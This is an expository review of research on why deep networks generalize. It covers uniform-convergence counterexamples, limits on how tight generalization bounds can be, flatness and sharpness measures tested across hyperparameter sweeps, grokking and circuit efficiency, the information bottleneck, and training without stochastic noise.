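Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked whether the newer bounds on the gap between training and test error shrink as the training set grows. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one example per training step, until each network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. With m training examples, the test error fell as m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times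 as much data reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more.

This happened because the bounds divide by √m but also multiply by the product of a measure of each layer's weight size, and that product grew roughly in proportion to m. The weights' distance from their starting values also grew, at least as fast as m^0.4. The bounds improved when each training step used more examples.

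A better formula might fix this, so Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which no choice of H helps. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/m. The noise part is D independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. After one gradient step from all-zero weights, a linear classifier's weights on the signal are 2mu, and its weights on the noise are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

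The score is the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive score means a correct answer. If D is 1,024m, the scores are as follows.

| Input | Score from the signal | Score from the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training input with its noise negated | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

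The classifier misclassifies only about 3 in 100,000 new inputs, yet it misclassifies every example in a copy of its training set with the noise negated. The same holds for nearly every training set one could draw, each with its own noise-negated copy.

The rest of the argument takes four steps.

1. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so a negated training set is exactly as likely as the original.
2. Uniform convergence lets a theorist ignore a fraction δ of possible training sets, but it has to be the same fraction for every classifier.
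3. If δ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all training sets the theorist has kept both the set and its negated copy.
4. Most classifiers trained on such a set have almost no test error and an error of 100% on the copy. The cap ε must therefore be close to 1.

Shrinking H does not help, because the argument already uses only classifiers that the algorithm really produces, all of them with tiny test errors.

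Nagarajan and Kolter got the same effect from a trained network. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs. Its test error fell as about m^−0.5, where m is the number of training points. But when they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all the moved points wrong, even with 60,000 training points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points, which hardly affect the test error but make uniform convergence fail.

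The proof covers caps on the gap in both directions, which is what existing techniques provide, so it might not apply to a purely one-sided technique. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

### A defense by substitution

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, concede that the technique fails when one applies it to the learned classifier itself. Their proposal is to apply it to a substitute that stays close to the learned classifier but depends less on the details of the training set. On average over training sets, the gap of the learned classifier h splits exactly into three parts, where Q is the substitute:

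gap of h = (test error of h − test error of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h)

Uniform convergence only has to handle the middle part.

They demonstrate this on a problem with the same flaw. Inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the label says whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the opposites of its training inputs, the strings with every bit flipped. With n training examples, its test error is at most n/2^(2d), which is negligible. For the substitute, they replace the first k bits of each training input with random bits. The substitute then gets any particular opposite wrong with a probability of only about 1/2^k. With strings of 100 bits, 1,000 examples and k = 20, their bound on the original classifier's gap is about 1.4%, while uniform convergence alone gives nearly 100%.

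This keeps the technique useful as one component of a proof. It gives less support to the hope that uniform convergence could explain generalization by itself, since a separate argument has to show that h and Q have similar errors. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem, an obvious substitute is the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Uniform convergence handles that classifier easily, but showing that the original has nearly the same test error requires calculating the effect of the noise directly, and that calculation provides most of the explanation. Negrea and colleagues also warn that the method can become circular. If the substitute doesn't depend on the training set at all, the formula still holds but reduces to the statement that the gap equals itself.

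### No bound is tight everywhere

An upper bound on a model's error can be correct but far too high. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no bound calculated only from the training set and the learned classifier can be uniformly tight for overparameterized models.

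To see why, suppose a network can fit any assignment of two labels to 1,000 images. It is trained on 500 of them, and the learned classifier labels all 500 correctly. This could have happened in two ways.

- The algorithm ignores its data and always outputs this one classifier, which happens to match the true labels everywhere. The error over all 1,000 images is 0.
- The algorithm fitted the 500 training labels, and its guesses for the other images have nothing to do with their true labels. It gets about 250 of them wrong, so the error is 25%.

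The bound has the same inputs in both cases, so it must return the same number. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 points either way. The theorem extends this to any class of classifiers that can fit every labeling of some set of inputs at least twice as large as the training set. It shows that every estimate is off by about 1/8 or more for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and labels.

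Gastpar and colleagues prove that bounds that also use knowledge of the algorithm face a trade-off: if an algorithm learns certain families of functions well, no bound for it is tight on all data. In one of their examples, there are 11 possible labels, and a learned rule is either perfect or wrong on 10/11 of all inputs. For the algorithms they consider, any estimate of the rule's error is off by about 0.45 or more at least 40% of the time, and tossing a coin would do only slightly worse.

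They stress that their result doesn't depend on a single pathological case, and illustrate it with ordinary image collections such as MNIST. But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible labeling of the images, and nearly all of these labelings are noise. The theorem resembles the random-label experiment in this respect, and a defender of a bound can fairly say that no one needs it to be tight for such tasks.

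The theorem also allows a bound to be tight in a particular case. The compression bound that Wilson cites for CIFAR10 is an example, though it would be useless for a network that had a long description but happened to match the true labels perfectly. Testing on held-out data also gives an accurate estimate of a network's generalization, but does not explain it.

Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound say which data or algorithms it is meant to be tight for, though they acknowledge that other researchers read the result differently. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), takes a similar view and suggests using information about the data, which could come from unlabeled examples. It reports that the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree on unlabeled inputs closely tracks their test error.

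### When an artificial case counts

Even a contrived counterexample refutes a claim that something is always or necessarily true. Many generalization bounds place no restrictions on the data or the algorithm, so they cover contrived cases too. But a constructed counterexample refutes a claim about what happens in practice only if the same failure shows up in ordinary training.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) defends flatness against such constructions. It grants that one can construct "pathological counterexamples", but argues that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in practice. Part of its evidence is the comparison of more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), in which measures of sharpness did best. This is a reasonable defense of the correlation,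 since the two-weight example doesn't show how often training ends in lopsided weights.

The repaired measures can also fail under ordinary training. The path norm adds up products of weights along every route through a network, so rescaling layers against each other doesn't change it. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, computed it for an image classifier, ResNet-50, while changing only the optimizer or the step size. With Adam, a common optimizer, and a step size of 0.01, the path norm was near 0.1 and showed no steady trend as the training set grew. At a step size of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the set grew. The test error barely changed between the two step sizes. This failure differs from the one Dinh and colleagues constructed and is arguably worse for the measure, because it occurred without anyone rescaling the weights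 by hand.

Zhang and Louis also found a training procedure that reproduces something close to the original failure. For networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of their weights, they prove that a run with a fixed step size can be matched by one with an exponentially growing step size and a corresponding schedule of weight decay. Both runs make the same predictions at every step, but measures that depend on the size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude. This is still some distance from ordinary practice, since few people would train a network with an exponentially growing step size.

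In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured the sharpness of standard image classifiers using relative flatness and another measure that is robust to layer rescaling. Among networks trained without regularization, flatter ones had smaller generalization gaps. But networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation, or a method designed to seek flat minima often ended up sharper than the unregularized ones and still generalized better. Flatness can therefore predict better generalization among networks trained the same way but fail to do so across training methods, even with commonly used settings.

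The case against uniform convergence is less complete. The MNIST experiment used real data, but it shows only that particular bounds fail, mainly when training uses very small batches. The demonstration that uniform convergence itself fails uses artificial data. It requires altering a training set without changing its probability, and handwritten digits have no obvious symmetry that would allow this, such as negating the noise or swapping two spheres. The evidence supports roughly what Nagarajan and Kolter's title claims, that uniform convergence "may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning".

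Opazo tested a related claim, first with a constructed counterexample and then with trained networks. Other researchers had turned the upper bound on relative flatness into a certificate, a guarantee that small changes to an input raise the loss by no more than a stated amount. They assumed that once training brings the average gradient to zero, each example's gradient is also zero. Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the same input, two with label 1 and one with label 0. At the best fit the three gradients cancel, but none is zero, and a 1% change to the input raises the loss on a label-1 example by more than 210 times what the certificate's formula allows. Opazo then looked for the same error in five trained image classifiers, using 2,048 test images. For every classifier and every image, changing the network's internal features by at most 0.3% of their size raised the loss by more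 than the curvature term alone allows.

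## Sweeps over training settings, scored by the worst case

Researchers test whether flatter networks usually generalize better by training thousands of networks under different settings and checking whether sharpness rises and falls with the generalization gap. They can test any other generalization measure the same way.

### Averaging over settings

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR10, varying seven settings: batch size (the number of examples per training step), step size, dropout, weight decay, optimizer, depth and width. They used every combination of three values per setting, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained every network to about the same training loss, 0.01. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, networks that trained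 faster would have reached a lower training loss, and that difference alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap.

They scored 40 measures with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

If three networks have gaps of 1, 2 and 3 points and the measure ranks the last two in the wrong order, then two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = 1/3.

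A measure can get a respectable τ by tracking a single setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracks only depth, and guesses between networks of equal depth, would reach 0.362 over all their networks. So they also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged across the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this final average, called Ψ.

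| Measure | Step size | Depth | Dropout | Width | Ψ (all seven settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.269 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness combined with weight norm | 0.716 | 0.816 | −0.359 | 0.185 | 0.398 |
| Path norm | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.178 | 0.311 |
| Weight norm | 0.174 | 0.330 | −0.516 | −0.170 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | 0 | −0.909 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.154 |
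| Spectral bound | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.240 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.536 | 0.717 | 0.657 | 0.360 | 0.487 |

The measure in the top row comes from a search for the largest change to the weights, relative to their size, that keeps training error at or below 10% even in the worst direction found. A network is sharper if that change is smaller. Using relative changes largely avoids the rescaling problem. This measure even beat the last row, which is the true gap plus random noise of about two percentage points. The spectral bound, which multiplies together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input, did worse than guessing.

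These results made sharpness the leading candidate. But the share of pairs a measure gets wrong is (1 − Ψ)/2, so the measure with a Ψ of 0.516 gets the direction right for only about 76% of pairs. A high average can also hide failure on a single setting. The measure in the second row has the second-highest Ψ of the real measures in the table, yet it is wrong on about 68% of the pairs that differ only in dropout.

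### The worst environment

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging results across conditions. They argue that a theory meant to explain generalization over a range of conditions is only as strong as its weakest prediction in that range.

They define an environment e as a pair of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 3 against a depth of 4 with everything else equal. Training with different random seeds gives many pairs of networks for each environment. If C and G are the measure and the gap for one network, and C′ and G′ are those for the other, the sign-error is

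SE(e) = ½ · average of [ 1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C) ]

which is the share of pairs in which the two move in opposite directions, with a tie counting as half an error. The robust sign-error over a family F of environments is the supremum, here simply the largest value:

sup over e in F of SE(e)

A measure that is always right in nine environments and always wrong in a tenth has an average sign-error of 0.1 but a robust sign-error of 1, so it scores 90% on average and 0% in the worst case. A second measure that is right 80% of the time in each of the ten environments has a lower average score but a higher worst-case score. The average also depends on which environments the experimenter included. If there were nine environments like the tenth instead of one, the first measure's average would fall from 90% to 50%.

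Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 and SVHN with five step sizes, five depths, five widths and four training set sizes. They ran each of the 1,000 combinations of dataset and settings with ten seeds. They then evaluated 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks, leaving out pairs whose test errors were too close to tell apart. Every measure ranked all the pairs in the wrong order in at least one environment.

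They then split the results by setting to find out where the failures came from.

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some based on products of the layers' weight norms rose instead in certain environments, mostly with shallow, narrow networks. This is the failure that Nagarajan and Kolter had found with an experiment designed for it, and here the worst-case score picked it out automatically.
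- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. A flatness measure relative to weight size did well when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all of its failures were on CIFAR10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.
- **Width.** Every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1, but width hardly affected the gap in these networks. Only 328 of 4,000 width environments had differences large enough to score.
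- **Step size.** Measures based on weight norms did best.

The measures still had some predictive value. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the size of the gap from each measure, choosing the line with the smallest worst-case error across all settings. Many measures beat a baseline that predicted the same gap for every setting, and the flatness and path-norm measures were among the best.

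### Is the worst case too harsh?

A measure that works almost everywhere is useful, and it seems unreasonable to give it the lowest possible score because of one odd environment.

Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and reply that the family F should match that scope. Their example is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights w that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. One valid bound on its error grows with the length of w. This bound can be informative among classifiers trained in the usual way, because classes that lie close together require longer weights. But only the sign of the score determines the class, so multiplying w by ten after training increases the bound without changing any decisions. A theory based on this bound can reasonably exclude such rescaling from its scope,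 but it must still be tested on every change in the ordinary training settings.

This is a good reply if the proponent chooses F beforehand. For example, several measures were fairly robust in 90% of the environments on SVHN alone. Someone who, after seeing this result, limits the claim to SVHN-like data has a new hypothesis and needs new networks to test it.

The worst-case score also tends to be too high, because it is the largest of thousands of noisy estimates. With ten networks on each side and no pairs discarded, a measure unrelated to the setting would have about a 1 in 185,000 chance of being wrong on all 100 pairs in an environment. But the study kept environments with the equivalent of as few as 12 usable pairs. If those came from three networks on one side and four on the other, the chance would be 1 in 35. A single complete failure in an environment with so few pairs is therefore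 weak evidence. The depth results are much stronger because many environments agree. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile of the sign-errors, which is less sensitive to one bad environment.

### Measures that move when the error does not

Sign-errors can only be computed when the generalization gap changes, which is why most of the width environments dropped out. Zhang and Louis test the opposite case, where a small change in training leaves the test error about the same. They argue that a good measure should then stay about the same too. Their audit stresses measures in three ways: changing the optimizer or step size while the training set grows, continuing to train after the network has fitted every training label, and making the data harder.

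The path norm fails all three. Changing the optimizer shifts it by orders of magnitude, just as changing Adam's step size did. With a step size of 0.01 and small training sets, it was around 100,000 under SGD with momentum and 0.1 under Adam. When training continued past a perfect fit, it fell slowly under SGD and kept rising under Adam. As Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the training labels, the path norm under SGD fell at a step size of 0.001 but rose at 0.1, so a sweep at only one of these step sizes could lead to the opposite conclusion from a sweep at the other.

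These are extreme cases. Zhang and Louis also calculated how much each measure typically differs between two networks whose test errors are within one percentage point of each other. The difference was a factor of about 3 for the path norm and only about 1.1 for the best flatness-related measures. It was about 10²⁸ for the product of the layers' spectral norms, because small differences multiply over dozens of layers.

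A measure can be steadier and still miss something important. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the prior-probability bound that Wilson uses from a single network to a random cloud of networks around the trained one. The version that Zhang and Louis examined most closely is

√[ ( ‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10 ) / n ]

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, n is the number of training examples, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and σ is the most random noise the weights can take before the training error passes 10%. Its values were nearly identical for MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10, although the test errors were clearly different and fell at different rates as the training set grew.

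A bound on functions rather than weights did better. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights fits all n training labels. For two classes and a network that fits its training data, the test error ε satisfies, with high probability,

−ln(1 − ε) < [ ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1)

where δ and γ are small allowed chances of failure. If the labels are random and every labeling is equally likely, P is 2⁻ⁿ. With 10,000 examples and both chances set at 5%, the bound is then about 50%, which is also the true error. If the labels are regular enough that P is 2^(−n/10), the bound drops to about 7%. In Zhang and Louis's tests it ranked the three datasets correctly, rose with label corruption and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. It also passed a test with scrambled images. A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so applying one fixed shuffle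 to every image makes no difference to it, and the bound stayed at 0.142. Independent random shuffles destroyed the signal, and the bound rose to 0.532, with a test error of about 0.5.

This bound has serious limits, most of which Zhang and Louis acknowledge. They compute P with a Gaussian process that stands in for an infinitely wide network, so it leaves out feature learning. The guarantee covers a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may differ from the one that training finds. P also doesn't depend on the optimizer or the step size. In Dziugaite and colleagues' step-size environments, the bound would therefore be the same for both settings in every comparison, so it would avoid fragility by making no prediction and have a sign-error of exactly 0.5.

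Zhang and Louis also criticize very tight bounds based on compression, the approach Wilson favors. They found that most of such a bound's value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose toward its test error as the training set grew, while the complexity term barely changed. The bound can therefore be close to the true error without explaining why the original network, which has almost no training error, generalizes.

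They don't treat stability as sufficient either. The number of weights stays the same when only the optimizer changes, but it had a negative Ψ in Jiang and colleagues' study.

### Sharpness in larger networks

Jiang and colleagues had used small convolutional networks and two easy datasets. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied transformers, using sharpness measures that don't change when layers are rescaled. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, which should have made the test easier to pass. For 56 image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. Across their experiments, sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the step size, and a larger step size could help or hurt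 generalization depending on the setup.

They also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and BERT, an early language model. In several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a different source than the training data. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) likewise reports that flatter versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet consistently did worse on such data. It found the sharpness of individual layers more informative for models made by mixing the original and fine-tuned weights. For predicting the effects of fine-tuning, these results matter more than those on CIFAR10.

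Defenders of sharpness have responded with new measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) measures how unevenly curvature is spread across directions. Two directions with curvatures of 100 and 100 count as flatter than two with 1 and 0.01, which is quite far from the usual meaning of "flat". The paper reports stronger rank correlations than older measures had on several image classifiers, again comparing only networks of the same architecture. But its formula has an adjustable number, and it plots the version with the highest correlation. It gives a rule for choosing that number from the pattern of curvatures, and the rule matched the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A sweep that fixed the number by this rule in advance and reported the worst environment would be a harder test.

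Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspect that earlier studies lost information by merging sharpness and complexity into one number. They keep the two apart and predict only that a network lower on both will have the smaller gap. Their score is the share of such predictions that turn out wrong:

contradiction rate = wrong predictions / pairs in which one network is lower on both

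The best of 16 combinations of four sharpness and four complexity measures did well across many architectures, optimizers and datasets. Measuring sharpness with larger changes to the weights was often much more useful than measuring the curvature right at the minimum. Measuring complexity by the size of the network's outputs, which rescaling doesn't affect, was more reliable than using its weights.

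This is the most encouraging of the later results for sharpness, but the claim is narrower. It does not apply when one network is flatter and the other simpler, which would be about half of all pairs if the two properties were unrelated. A report of a low contradiction rate should therefore include the share of pairs it covers. Even combinations that worked well elsewhere explained some training conditions poorly, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would fix this or whether a third factor is missing.

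## Interventions that separate properties which usually occur together

A hyperparameter sweep can show that sharpness and the generalization gap are correlated, but not that one causes the other, because a new step size or optimizer changes many properties of a network at once. When two properties, A and B, both tend to accompany good generalization, an experimenter can test which one matters by changing A while trying to hold B fixed. A is not necessary if networks without it still generalize, and it is not sufficient if networks with it fail to generalize.

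### Neural collapse and flatness

Most networks start to generalize while they are still fitting their training data, so it is hard to tell which came first. In grokking, however, a network fits its training set perfectly while staying near chance on new data, and generalizes only after much more training. Researchers first saw this in small networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock.

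Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used grokking to compare two candidate causes. Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in training. In the last hidden layer, the activations for each class bunch tightly around their average, and the class averages spread out evenly. Some theorists conjectured that generalization requires it. The rival candidate was relative flatness, the curvature measure that corrects for the size of the weights. To measure collapse, Han and colleagues used

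NCC = sum over pairs of classes c, c′ of (V_c + V_c′) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

where μ_c is the average activation for class c and V_c is the spread around it. A low value means strong collapse.

In a transformer learning modular arithmetic, NCC was already falling while the network memorized, but the network became flat only when it began to generalize. This timing favors flatness as the explanation for generalization, but generalizing might have caused the flatness, or something else might have caused both. Han and colleagues therefore intervened on each property separately.

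First, they subtracted a multiple of NCC from the training loss, which rewards the network for keeping its classes scattered. An image classifier, ResNet-18, still reached about 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as with normal training, and it stayed flat while NCC climbed. (In their abstract they also report that encouraging collapse made no difference, but they describe experiments only on preventing it.)

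Then they rewarded sharpness in the same way. All four models in the table still fitted their training data almost perfectly.

| Model and task | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, sharpness rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, 100 classes of ImageNet | 43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, sentiment in five grades | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, sentiment in five grades | 45% | 37% |

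When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy rose to about the normal level, which they compare to grokking.

Collapse and flatness usually appear together because training can keep lowering a collapsed network's loss in a way that also makes it flatter. In a fully collapsed network, each class's last-layer weights equal λ times the offset of that class's average from the overall average. Training can lower the loss by raising λ, and an upper bound on relative flatness, where lower values mean flatter, then falls exponentially. With ten classes whose averages lie at distance 1 from the center, the bound drops from about 1.5 at λ = 10 to less than 0.0001 at λ = 20.

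The flatness result doesn't show that flatness is necessary for generalization. Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so a sharp network with 60% accuracy generalizes quite a lot. With a reward one-tenth as strong, the network was still sharp and its accuracy was only slightly below 78%.

The collapse result also has limits. A version of ResNet-18 adapted to small images reached 94% accuracy with random crops and flips, but the intervention either failed to prevent collapse or made training unstable. We therefore don't know whether a network that accurate can do without collapse. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) attributes grokking to collapse. A direct test of this claim would prevent collapse in a network that groks, but Han and colleagues prevented it only in an image classifier that normally doesn't grok.

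The most direct challenge came from Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, who intervened in the opposite direction. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, trains a network on the highest loss it can find within a small distance of the current weights, which pushes it toward flat regions. Harwani trained small transformers on modular addition with SAM, with weight decay, with both and with neither. SAM alone made the networks much flatter, but they kept on memorizing. Weight decay alone produced grokking, and adding SAM made it happen up to four times sooner, counted in passes through the data. (The saving in computation is smaller, because each SAM step needs two gradient calculations.)

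An example simple enough to work out by hand shows how this can happen. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two entries. A memorizing network has one hidden unit for each training string and outputs zero for every other string. A generalizing network needs only four units, one for each combination of the first two entries. With strings of ten entries, 100 training strings and Harwani's scale parameter set to 1, the trace of the second-derivative matrix, a measure of flatness, is 12 for both networks, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The sum of squared weights is 9,200 for the memorizing network and 16 for the generalizing one, so weight decay can favor the generalizing network.

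Han and colleagues claimed that flatness is necessary for generalization, but they had pointed out that a flat network can still fail if the features it learned don't represent new data well. The SAM experiment, which shows that flatness is not sufficient, is therefore consistent with their view. Harwani's other finding, that sharp solutions often generalize, is evidence against their claim.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

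If weight decay drives grokking, the generalizing solution must need smaller weights than the memorizing one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory with predictions that nobody had tested. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into outputs. They suppose that the network can learn two kinds, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. In their theory, the network learns the memorizing circuit first because it is quicker to learn. Weight decay then gradually shifts weight toward the generalizing circuit, which is more efficient, and test accuracy jumps.

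The predictions come from asking what happens as the training set shrinks.

1. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The generalizing circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency stays constant.
2. For very small training sets, memorizing should be cheaper. At some critical size the two circuits are therefore equally efficient.
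3. If a network that has already grokked continues training on fewer examples than this, weight decay should favor memorizing, and the network should lose its ability to generalize. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.
4. The strength of weight decay should not affect where this happens, because it raises the cost of both circuits in the same proportion.

"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" studied memorization and generalization in separate networks. It trained on random labels to get networks that only memorize. To get networks that only generalize, it used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the known trigonometric method for modular addition. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the generalizing networks did not.

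In the ungrokking experiment, a one-layer transformer trained on every sum modulo 113 and then on only a subset of them. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero. The curves of test accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, and the same pattern appeared on many other tasks.

This was a risky prediction. Researchers already knew about catastrophic forgetting, in which networks often lose old abilities when they learn new material. But Varma and colleagues added no new material, and the general idea of forgetting doesn't imply that there would be a sharp threshold or that the result wouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The lack of dependence is especially surprising because the theory explains the effect entirely through weight decay. Ungrokking is also an effect of fine-tuning, so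 the theory correctly predicted what fine-tuning would do, although in a very simple network.

Semi-grokking is delayed generalization that stops at a middling accuracy. It could occur near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, one of them reaching 83% test accuracy. They acknowledge that the theory does not strictly imply this result, since training could have settled on just one circuit. The theory led them to a new observation, but failing to find semi-grokking would not have refuted it, so semi-grokking is much weaker evidence than ungrokking.

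The biggest gap in Varma and colleagues' explanation is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly. They consider the explanation incomplete rather than wrong, and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favor efficient circuits. This is plausible, but until someone measures that extra effect independently, it can be used to explain almost any result from training without weight decay. The explanation may also depend on the optimizer. Harwani cites a study in which networks trained with a different optimizer generalized with much larger weights, and limits the claim about weight decay accordingly.

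### Compression and the activation function

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that networks generalize by discarding irrelevant detail. Their information bottleneck theory tracks the mutual information between a layer's activations and the input, which is the number of bits the activations reveal about the input. They reported that this number rises during a short first phase of training and falls during a longer second phase. They argued that the second phase, compression, causes good generalization, and that compression results from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each training step from a small random batch of examples.

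Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested whether generalization depends on hidden layers losing information about the input during training. They replaced the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and +1. With the rectifier, which has no upper limit, the information in the hidden layers rose throughout training. Both kinds of network generalized well.

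Networks can also compress while overfitting. When Saxe and colleagues trained the tanh network on 30% of the data, it overfitted modestly but still compressed. Networks with no nonlinearity never compressed, although some generalized well and others badly. The tanh networks still compressed when trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from the gradient updates.

The activation function matters because of how researchers measure the information. If a network adds no noise, its exact activations usually determine the input, and the mutual information is infinite. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to +1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. With this binning, one tanh unit can carry at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. As its weight grows during training, nearly all its activations land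 in the two outermost bins, and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. The binning causes this loss, since tanh is one-to-one and the exact activation still identifies the input.

Defenders of the theory could reply that fixed bins suit tanh better than a function with no upper limit. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression with methods that adapt to the activations. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided the choice of bins by using quantized networks, whose activations can take only a limited set of values, which makes the information finite and possible to calculate exactly. With tanh, only the last hidden layer compressed, and with the rectifier no hidden layer did.

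The exact calculation is the better evidence, and it supports Saxe and colleagues' conclusion that compression is not a general feature of training. But it doesn't refute the narrower idea that networks discard irrelevant input. When Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, its information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, though its total information did not. This happened while the network was fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

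### Training without randomness, and without gradients

Many researchers thought the randomness of SGD helped networks generalize, for example by steering them toward flat minima. Their evidence was that networks trained with very large batches usually generalized worse. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, suspected that this had more to do with how researchers tuned the training than with randomness. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step and adjusted the procedure in stages.

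| Training procedure | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches of 128 images | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All images at every step, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

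The gradient penalty comes from earlier theoretical work. To a good approximation, SGD with step size τ behaves as if it were minimizing not only the loss but also

(τ/4) × average over batches of ‖gradient of the loss on that batch‖²

Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, using fixed groups of images. These runs still used random crops and flips. To remove all randomness during training, the researchers also trained on ten fixed, altered copies of the dataset. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies.

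A defender of the importance of noise can reply that the experiment replaced the effect of noise instead of removing it. Geiping and colleagues largely agree, concluding that noise is one way to get a useful bias and an explicit penalty is another. But longer training and the limit on the gradient recovered about 18 of the 20 points that full-batch training lost at first, before the penalty was added. SGD had taken 390 times as many steps in the first comparison, so poor optimization probably explains most of that difference.

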